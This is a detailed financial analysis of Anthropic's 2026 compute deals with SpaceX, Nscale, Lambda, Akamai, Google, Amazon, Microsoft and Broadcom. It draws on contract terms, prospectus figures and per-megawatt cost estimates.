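At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, the ratio in the SpaceX contract, 83 megawatts would power about 59,000 GPUs and 125 megawatts about 89,000. The newest chips use more electricity each, so the real number could be lower. That many GPUs would be enough to train a capable model if they were all similar and on one site, but there would be far fewer of them than the nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier.

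The CoreWeave contract would add modestly to Anthropic's total capacity. According to Ranasinghe, OpenAI told its investors in April that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025. That figure may be low, because OpenAI was trying to make its rival look short of computing. The CoreWeave contract would add between 6% and 9% to it. Ten days later, Amazon promised Anthropic nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, roughly eight to twelve times what the CoreWeave contract would add.

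## May to September 2026: SpaceX and a series of smaller cloud companies

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which already had chips running. SpaceX had bought Musk's AI company xAI three months earlier, acquiring the Grok models, which compete with Claude, and the Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. By the end of September Anthropic had also agreed to rent from at least four smaller companies: Volta, Nscale, Lambda and Akamai.

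### SpaceX's Colossus data centres

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the older site. It expected more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". The same day it doubled Claude Code's five-hour allowance on its paid plans, ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic attributed these changes to its agreement with SpaceX and other recent agreements. This is good evidence that the spring limits came from a shortage of chips, because Anthropic eased them as soon as it had arranged for more.

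SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May, in the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity built up. That comes to nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures for WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

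The payments cover more than the chips announced on 6 May. Anthropic had since extended the agreement to Colossus II, as its co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, wrote in a post reported by Verdict. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, puts the total at about 325,000 GPUs across both sites. Dividing $15 billion a year by 300 megawatts therefore overstates the price per megawatt. If each of the extra 105,000 chips uses as much electricity as a chip in Colossus 1, Anthropic is renting about 443 megawatts at $34 million a year per megawatt. If they are newer chips that need 2 kilowatts each, the price falls to about $29 million.

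Anthropic pays about $5.27 an hour per GPU. In April, a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour on the spot market, and Colossus 1 also contains older Hopper chips. TechInformed lists Hopper H100s and H200s there alongside Blackwell GB200s. SpaceX's fee also covers storage, networking and ordinary processors, but Anthropic still seems to have paid extra for machines it could use immediately.

### Why a rival rents out its chips

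Musk said SpaceX didn't need all of the capacity it had built. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another reason for renting out the site, reported by Bloomberg. SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, which made the site hard to use for Grok.

The two explanations are compatible. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. A site with three kinds of GPU is a poor addition to a training run, but Anthropic can run separate copies of Claude on each kind. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly help Pro and Max subscribers, which suggests that the capacity was mainly for inference.

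SpaceX also needed the money. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI business had an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, and it spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings. Anthropic's payments of $3.75 billion a quarter would be more than four times the AI business's revenue for that quarter. SpaceX was about to go public, and a customer this large probably made its spending on data centres easier to defend.

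Other companies soon agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX too. Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google was already supplying Anthropic with TPUs, so one of Anthropic's largest suppliers was also turning to SpaceX for extra chips. Reflection AI, a developer of open-source models, signed an agreement with SpaceX later in June.

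Anthropic was now paying SpaceX, a competitor, enough to help finance SpaceX's next models. SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor, a programming tool that competes with Claude Code. Anthropic also expressed interest in helping SpaceX develop several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit, but committed no money. SpaceX expected to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

### What the 90-day exit means

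Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but this right applies only after the first three months. The first public version of SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), did not include the three-month condition, which SpaceX had added by 1 June. On 28 May, Musk had described the arrangement as a 180-day lease, which fits three months plus 90 days. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk also wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's".

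Under those terms, either side could have ended the agreement by early November 2026. Anthropic was therefore firmly committed to at most six monthly payments, or $7.5 billion of the reported $45 billion. This is very different from a minimum commitment such as the one to Amazon.

The short term let SpaceX take the chips back for Grok or rent them to another customer at a higher price. It also helped SpaceX respond when the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether the company should publish the contracts. A company must publish contracts that its business substantially depends on. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave and other customers would readily take the capacity.

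Anthropic can use the same clause if cheaper chips become available or demand for Claude falls. But SpaceX, a competitor, can also take away hundreds of thousands of GPUs at 90 days' notice. Anthropic's engineers could move the work to another supplier's Nvidia chips fairly easily, but in the market of 2026 the company would have struggled to find that much free capacity in time. The clause is more useful to SpaceX while chips are scarce, and would be more useful to Anthropic in a glut.

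Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported the same exit terms for Reflection AI. SpaceX evidently wanted this flexibility with its tenants in general, which supports Musk's account of who asked for it.

### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

Anthropic kept adding to the SpaceX agreements. In September, Reuters reported from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that they were worth up to $84.5 billion, according to 龙's Chinese summary, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. The maximum was $120.5 billion in the version Anthropic published on 26 October. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December, and would then pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the June rate.

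Either company can still end the two agreements on 90 days' notice, but both are now bound for longer because notice can be given only from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other. If either gave notice as early as possible, the first agreement would end by early April and the second by the end of May. Even at the full rate from the start of November, Anthropic would owe less than $22 billion for the seven months through May, under a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

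Anthropic may never have to pay the full maximum, even if nobody cancels. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic would not reach $120.5 billion until the second half of 2029. If the agreements still end in May 2029, as they did under the June terms, between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion would remain unspent.

SpaceX's accounts show that a client it calls Customer B provided 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.03 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. The revenue averages about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June rate and the full rate, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering chips. Such a large share of revenue also makes SpaceX's claim that it doesn't depend on Anthropic harder to accept than it was in June.

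Anthropic risks a shortage of computing capacity in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, Amended* that the SpaceX agreements can end before the long-term capacity meant to replace them arrives. One of the larger replacements, from Nscale, starts only in late 2027.

### Volta and AMD

On 4 August, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a newly launched cloud company. In *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, Stanciuc (2026) called it Volta's most important contract. Forkast describes Volta as seven months old, probably counting from its founding rather than its public launch.

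A company that young has no record of paying its debts, so it has trouble borrowing for chips and buildings. According to Forkast, the arrangement includes a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit from J.P. Morgan, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company it backs does not. This lets the other parties rely on the bank's credit, but the letter covers only 13% of the contract's value. If Volta charges about $16 million a year per megawatt, as other new suppliers do, the contract would provide roughly 100 megawatts.

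Anthropic had also turned to AMD, which would provide two gigawatts of its MI450 GPUs for Claude and invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Some accounts call this a "$5 billion deal", but that figure is AMD's investment, not the price Anthropic will pay for the chips. The first gigawatt should arrive in 2027 at the earliest.

AMD's chips give Anthropic an alternative to Nvidia's, rather than another company to rent Nvidia's from. But Anthropic also has to support a fourth family of chips, which needs its own kernels and tests.

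### Nscale and Lambda

The Nscale contract, reported on 26 August, covers six years and about 460 megawatts for $45 billion. Nscale is a London company that separated from an Australian bitcoin miner in 2024. According to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026), it will install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in the first of three buildings at its Monarch campus in West Virginia and expects them to start coming online in late 2027. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew during the summer.

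According to planning documents, the whole 1.35-gigawatt campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. If costs are spread evenly, Anthropic's 460 megawatts would account for roughly $24 billion. Anthropic's $45 billion would be almost twice that, but Nscale must also pay for interest, fuel, maintenance and staff before it makes any profit. After six years, Nscale would still own the buildings and some ageing chips.

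At the end of August, Lambda, a cloud company in San Jose, California, signed a six-year contract with Anthropic worth $35 billion, according to a source familiar with the contract who spoke to AFP. The Wall Street Journal reported that Hut 8, which is also building Anthropic's site in Louisiana, will develop the data centre in Texas and lease it to Nvidia. Under this arrangement, Lambda will pay Nvidia for access, and Anthropic will pay Lambda. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* notes that Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) says the Lambda contract is for Vera Rubin chips as well, so Nvidia also supplies the chips.

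Lambda gains a building that it might have had trouble leasing on its own credit. But the arrangement leaves Anthropic more exposed to Nvidia, which now supplies the chips, backs the lease and provides part of Lambda's funding.

The Nscale and Lambda contracts both became public through unnamed sources. CNBC's information on Nscale came from people at the companies, and an Nscale spokesperson told Kobie (2026, *Reports*) that the company could not confirm the details. Better evidence came in October from Anthropic's draft prospectus, which put the two contracts together at up to $86 billion (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The prices reported earlier add up to $80 billion, which is close to that figure, and the other $6 billion may be for optional capacity.

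### Akamai and ordinary processors

The Akamai contract is the only one of the four that the supplier announced itself. Akamai is an American company best known for delivering websites and video from servers close to users. In September it said Anthropic had committed to spend $11.6 billion over seven years to meet what Akamai called "accelerating CPU workload demands".

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor in every ordinary computer. An accelerator performs huge numbers of similar calculations at once, while a CPU is better at running programs that make many different decisions in sequence, as most software does.

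Agents need both accelerators and CPUs. When Claude works on a programming task, the model runs on accelerators and generates a command, such as an instruction to test some code. Other software passes the command to a separate computer, usually isolated from other systems to limit the damage a mistake can do. That computer's CPU runs the code, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next step. Searching files, opening web pages and processing spreadsheets work the same way.

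Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and at each step the model takes 10 seconds to write a command and the CPU takes 20 seconds to run it. The task lasts 25 minutes, and the accelerator is free to serve other people for almost 17 of them. The isolated computer has to keep the task's files and programs ready throughout. If 100,000 such tasks are running at once, Anthropic needs 100,000 isolated computers, whereas 100,000 people asking simple chat questions need hardly any. Training a model on programming tasks creates the same demand, because it involves running the model's code to check whether it works.

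The companies haven't said which workloads Akamai will run, but agents are the most likely, given the growth of Claude Code. The environments agents run in don't need fast connections to one another, so Akamai can spread them over many smaller sites. Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon also included ordinary processors (Graviton chips).

Akamai expects to spend about $5.5 billion on equipment and facilities for the contract, according to *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026). It also gave Anthropic a warrant, a right to buy Akamai stock on set terms. Anthropic may therefore become a shareholder in Akamai, whereas Amazon, Google and AMD bought or promised to buy shares in Anthropic. It is unclear whether the $11.6 billion includes the more than $2.8 billion of spending in an earlier 2026 agreement.

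### Further deals

Anthropic continued to look for capacity. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial site that published 龙's article, also reported a $13.7 billion computing agreement with Rum Group in mid-September. Later that month it reported that Anthropic was in talks to lease up to a gigawatt of data-centre space, which would involve at least $40 billion of investment. In October, Parekh put the contracts still under negotiation at up to $150 billion, based on the draft prospectus. These negotiations may not lead to signed contracts, and some may concern the same capacity.

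### Comparing the contracts

SpaceX has two rows in the table because the later agreements changed the price and the exit terms. "Per year" is the total price divided by the length of the contract, except for SpaceX, where it is 12 monthly payments at the full rate.

| Supplier and date | Price and term | Per year | Per megawatt per year | Chips | Start | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 10 April | "Multibillion", multi-year; $6.8 billion unconfirmed | $1.4 billion, if $6.8 billion over five years | Unknown | Nvidia, several generations | Later in 2026 | CoreWeave confirmed the agreement but not the price |
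| SpaceX, terms in June | About $45 billion, to May 2029 | $15 billion | $29–34 million (estimate) | Nvidia, including Hopper and Blackwell | May 2026 | Both companies confirmed it |
| SpaceX, terms in October | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | $37 billion | Unknown | Nvidia in the June agreements; additions unclear | Full delivery expected in December 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus |
| Volta, 4 August | $10 billion, six years | $1.7 billion | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Bloomberg report |
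| Nscale, 26 August | $45 billion, six years | $7.5 billion | $16.3 million | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Late 2027 | Unnamed sources, later supported by Anthropic's draft prospectus |
| Lambda, 31 August | $35 billion, six years | $5.8 billion | About $16 million | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Unclear | Unnamed sources, later supported by Anthropic's draft prospectus |
| Akamai, September | $11.6 billion, seven years | $1.7 billion | Not comparable | CPUs | Unclear | Akamai announced it |

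At the full October rate, SpaceX costs about twice as much per year as the other five suppliers combined. But it is the contract Anthropic can leave most quickly, so the sum of the headline prices is a poor guide to what Anthropic owes. AFP counted at least $135 billion of computing deals in 2026 by 1 September, which matches the total for SpaceX, Volta, Nscale and Lambda. SpaceX's cancellable contract accounted for $45 billion of that, or a third.

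Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX roughly twice as much per megawatt as it will pay Nscale and Lambda, even though those companies will provide newer chips. In return for the higher price, Anthropic got a much shorter commitment and capacity in 2026 instead of late 2027.

Estimates by 22V Research help explain why that could be worthwhile. The firm assumed that Anthropic would average two gigawatts in 2026, keep the chips 60% busy and use half of the capacity for customers. At an average price of $1.75 per million tokens, Anthropic would take in $45 billion, or $45 million for each megawatt that serves customers, which is more than SpaceX's price. If the average price fell to $1.00, each of those megawatts would bring in about $26 million a year, and Anthropic would lose money on every megawatt it rented at SpaceX's June rate.

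## October and November 2026: what Anthropic's prospectus shows

Until October 2026, outsiders had to piece together Anthropic's computing contracts from press releases, suppliers' filings and unnamed sources. On 26 October Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed its prospectus and would list its shares on Nasdaq. The first version left the share price and several totals blank. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amendment on 2 November that added third-quarter results and a total for the company's commitments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 10 November, and the company went public later that month.

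### Why the press printed so many totals

Journalists who read the October prospectus gave very different totals for the same contracts. Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn gave at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then published its own figure of $895.4 billion, which rose to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) later counted $671.5 billion.

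| Total | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud contracts, including those with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | The same contracts plus chip leases |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed, including some from after 30 September |
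| $900.9 billion | 10 November | An update of the $895.4 billion |
| $671.5 billion | 14 November | Signed contracts on AIStockWire's own list, at their maximum value |

The individual contracts add up to Kahn's totals. The October minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft plus the maximum for SpaceX come to $389.9 billion. The $86 billion maximum for Nscale and Lambda raises the sum to about $476 billion. Adding the top estimate for later TPUs and $125.2 billion of chip leases gives about $751 billion.

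Forlini mistakenly wrote that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of agreements on 31 December 2025. On that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The total, about $105 billion, is a quarter of Forlini's figure. Anthropic also signed its main contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX in 2026. The $417 billion most likely covers agreements signed after 31 December. Companies' annual accounts normally include a note about important events after the end of the year.

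Another press total, about $637 billion, is harder to explain. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and its unstarted leases to $321.4 billion. Adding the $50.2 billion of unstarted leases from December gives $637.2 billion. If the press total comes from this sum, it probably counts some leases twice, but the match may be a coincidence.

The $900.9 billion is the most complete figure, but Anthropic could spend more. In October, Anthropic left the later TPU capacity out of its table of commitments because the price depends on how much its suppliers deliver and on what terms. If the November total also excludes that capacity, adding it would bring the total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

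Anthropic could spend less than $900.9 billion. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of the contracts on its list as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The second group presumably includes the SpaceX contracts, which either side can end early.

### What Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The firmest commitments are the minimum payments to the three hyperscalers. Sean gives these terms from the 2 November amendment:

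| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only if Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |

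The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", a payment that makes up the difference if Anthropic spends less than the minimum. If Anthropic moved much of its work elsewhere and spent only $12 billion a year with Google, by July 2033 it would have spent $88 billion and would owe another $33.3 billion for computing it never used. The contracts allow some adjustments and exceptions (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), but low demand is not grounds for cancelling.

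A breach clause protects Anthropic if a supplier fails to do what it promised, but not if Trainium turns out to be worse value than a rival chip in 2032. Anthropic would still have four years of payments to Amazon left.

The Microsoft contract is easier to reduce because Anthropic can cancel a late block without ending the whole agreement. This could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. It didn't say whether any of that capacity was for Anthropic.

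These figures also confirm that the "more than $100 billion" Anthropic promised Amazon in April was a minimum. The Microsoft commitment is now about 50% larger than the $30 billion announced in November 2025, perhaps because Anthropic took some of the additional capacity it was offered.

The minimum for Google in the prospectus is still hard to compare with earlier reports. Zinner had previously cited a figure of $200 billion over five years, but he could not establish whether it covered the same agreements.

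### Bills, revenue and cash

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, but computing costs rose 77%.

| Period | Computing and infrastructure cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | 55% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 58% |

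The long improvement came from revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had reserved earlier. It reversed in the third quarter, when Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the change mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. It said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.

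That $5.0 billion was about half of the quarter's computing bill. SpaceX earned almost exactly the same amount in those three months from "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, so SpaceX probably accounts for most of the $5.0 billion. Anthropic's statement supports the earlier comparison of contract prices, in which SpaceX charged roughly twice as much per megawatt as Nscale or Lambda.

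Anthropic's bills are about to get much larger. As of the 10 November amendment, $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after 30 September, or about $17.7 billion a quarter. That is slightly more than Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter, and it doesn't include staff or other expenses. The company can afford this for a while. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements, according to Sean. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

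The payments rise further after that. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the remaining $380.9 billion falls within three and a quarter years:

$380.9 billion ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $67.8 billion a year. It would have to grow by about 70% from that level to equal the company's average annual computing commitments from late 2027 to 2030. That is modest compared with its recent growth of 47% in a single quarter, but the company warned investors that it expects growth to slow.

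Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend with its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, just over 1% of what it has since committed to spend. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

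Amodei discussed this problem at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, saying that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects growth to be better nine times out of ten. Anthropic's commitments have grown more than eightfold since then. If he still applies the same rule, his pessimistic forecast must also have risen a great deal.

### Anthropic Direct

In an ordinary cloud contract, one company provides the building, electricity, chips and staff for a single price. Anthropic arranges these things separately under an approach that the prospectus calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and construct and run the building, while Anthropic leases the chips inside. Forlini reports that Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors, and expects "long-term economic advantages".

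The separation lets Anthropic commit to a building first and to its chips later. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Buildings and grid connections can take years, while Anthropic generally arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Waiting lets it choose newer chips and better estimate how many it needs, though it has less room to change its plans for the building.

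Anthropic said its first data centre of this kind opened in 2026, and it named Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations. Forlini dates the first purchases and leases for Anthropic Direct to around 30 September 2026. This is probably another confusion with an accounting date, because a quarter ended that day and Anthropic had announced its project with Fluidstack ten months earlier.

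Anthropic owns very little of the computing equipment it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, equal to about a twentieth of its computing bill.

#### The TeraWulf site

In July 2026 TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner moving into AI data centres, signed a 20-year lease with Anthropic worth about $19 billion for a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky (Chen, 2026, *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*). TeraWulf will build three data centres on the site of a former aluminium smelter, with 401 megawatts for Anthropic's computers. It expects to open the first part in the second half of 2027 and finish in 2028.

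TeraWulf needs about $6 billion to build it. In December the company was preparing to borrow around $5 billion by selling high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is riskier, and to provide about $1 billion itself. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Google will guarantee the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade credit rating. Google gave a similar guarantee at River Bend in Louisiana, where the tenant is Fluidstack, not Anthropic.

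The rent works out at about $2.4 million a year per megawatt:

$19,000 million ÷ (20 years × 401 MW) ≈ $2.4 million

Anthropic will pay Nscale about $16.3 million a year per megawatt for a complete service that includes Nvidia's newest chips. The building therefore costs perhaps a seventh as much as the complete service, which is why delaying the choice of chips is so valuable.

The risk comes from the length of the Kentucky building's lease. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, so it could install four generations of chips there before the building's lease ends. If demand for Claude collapsed in 2035, Anthropic could stop leasing chips but would still owe more than a decade of rent.

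Some of Anthropic's other arrangements for power and data centres also run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Some sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no limit on the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's electricity purchases.

#### Broadcom's notes

Anthropic expects to pay $125.2 billion on its five-year chip leases, not counting interest. The leases are probably mostly for TPUs from Broadcom, which has agreed to lend Anthropic part of the rent.

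The contract took effect on 31 March 2026 and allows up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains how they work. Each quarter, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee for the chips. Instead of paying cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for the amount and repay it later. Broadcom never hands over any money, so Anthropic can't use the notes to pay for anything else.

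The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay the interest as it goes. Every quarter the interest joins the debt and begins to earn interest itself. If Anthropic used a note for $1 billion of rent and repaid it five years later, it would owe:

- at 9%: $1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion
- at 13%: $1 billion × (1 + 0.13/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.90 billion

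The notes help a company whose revenue is growing quickly, because it can use the chips now and pay for them when it is larger. But they make the chips much more expensive, and Anthropic had plenty of cash in late 2026. They may be most useful as insurance against a bad year, although Broadcom would then depend on a weakened customer for both rent and loan repayments.

#### The company that buys TPUs for Anthropic

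Outside investors also finance some of the chips. The roughly $36 billion debt deal that Augment described involves the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Under the deal, a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists only to own particular assets) buys the TPUs with borrowed money and repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent.

The lenders' main worry is that the chips will be worth very little when the lease ends. Broadcom supports the chips' residual value, so it bears some of the loss if they sell for less than expected. The debt belongs to the vehicle and stays off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic still has to pay the rent. The $125.2 billion of lease payments may include some or all of this deal, so the two amounts should not be added together.

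### Suppliers that are also investors, customers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and offer AI products that compete with Claude. The prospectus gives much more detail about the investments than the companies had announced:

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payments from Anthropic | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $44.9 billion |
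| Investment under the latest agreement | $5.0 billion | About $10.0 billion | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 |
| Further money available | Up to $15 billion | Up to $20 billion | None reported |
| What unlocks it | Milestones for computing capacity | Revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts | – |
| Limit on ownership | 12% | 14.99% | None reported |

In April, Amazon had said only that its further investment depended on "certain commercial milestones". The prospectus shows that these milestones concern computing capacity under its contracts with Anthropic. Amazon therefore invests more, in steps of $5 billion, as its own business with Anthropic grows. Google's money depends partly on revenue, and Google can delay it if Anthropic misses the targets. A delay would leave Anthropic without the money when it needed it most. Zinner reports that Anthropic had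 so far exceeded the targets every time.

Critics often call such deals circular, because a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to pay the supplier. The recent investments and promises in the table would total $55 billion if all three companies paid in full, about 20% of the $276.2 billion Anthropic must pay them. At least four-fifths of that money therefore has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

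Amazon's investment in Anthropic also gives it a strong reason to keep Anthropic supplied with chips. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion on 30 September, more than twice the minimum it will receive under the computing contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. More than half of this value comes from older loans that can convert into shares. The outstanding principal is $6.2 billion, but because the shares are now worth far more, Amazon valued the loans at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. A 10% fall in the value of Amazon's holding would cost it about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments.

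The suppliers have little direct control over Anthropic. They mainly hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes, and Amazon's and Google's contracts limit how much of the company they can own, though either can waive its limit. Their influence comes from supplying the chips. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short. They may also learn about its plans from how much computing it orders. A minimum commitment doesn't solve either problem. Anthropic could end a contract if the supplier seriously breached it, but it would then have to find replacement chips in the same tight market.

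### CoreWeave's absence from the prospectus

Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November amendment with other companies' filings and identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and landlords. Anthropic and the other company named each other in four of these, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Only one side named the other in twelve, and neither did in the remaining two, one of which was with CoreWeave.

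Suppliers were more likely to name Anthropic if its contract was large compared with their revenue. Nscale, SpaceX, Akamai and Broadcom all named it, and the yearly value of each contract was at least 39% of the supplier's revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet (4.1%), and Microsoft (2.1%) did not name it. Amazon was an exception, since it named Anthropic although the contract's yearly value was only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

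This pattern doesn't show how large the CoreWeave contract is. At the unconfirmed value of $6.8 billion over five years, the contract would bring in $1.36 billion a year, or 27% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Cape Fear Advisors found no company between 4.1% and 39%, so there is nothing to compare it with. Anthropic didn't name CoreWeave, but it didn't name Akamai either, and that contract is worth $11.6 billion, so a $6.8 billion contract could be too small for Anthropic to mention.

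It is certainly small next to the rest of Anthropic's commitments:

| | Amount | Share of $895.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums | $276.2 billion | 30.8% |
| Nscale and Lambda, maximum | $86 billion | 9.6% |
| Akamai | $11.6 billion | 1.3% |
| CoreWeave, unconfirmed price | $6.8 billion | 0.8% |

The CoreWeave contract would be only 1.5% of the total even if it were worth $13 billion, roughly the most that CoreWeave's published figures allow. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. That $6.8 billion increase was as large as the reported price of the CoreWeave agreement.

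### Counting by chip designer

Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave all provide Anthropic with Nvidia chips, so a problem with Nvidia's next generation could affect all five. Grouping the contracts by chip designer shows this risk more clearly than listing the contractors, which makes Anthropic's supply look widely spread.

inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* makes a simple version of this count. It divides three of the 2026 agreements among Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and calls the result "genuine supply optionality". The prospectus makes it possible to include more contracts. The table below treats all of Google's contract and the chip leases as TPUs, and all of Amazon's as Trainium. This is a simplification, since Google also rents out Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's contract includes ordinary processors.

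The first column of figures uses the maximum for SpaceX. The second includes only $22 billion for SpaceX, about the most Anthropic would owe if either side ended the agreement as early as possible. The third adds the lower estimate of $125 billion for the later TPU capacity.

| Chip designer | SpaceX at its maximum | SpaceX ends early | SpaceX ends early, with later TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, with Broadcom | $246.5 billion (40%) | $246.5 billion (48%) | $371.5 billion (58%) |
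| Nvidia | $258.2 billion (42%) | $159.7 billion (31%) | $159.7 billion (25%) |
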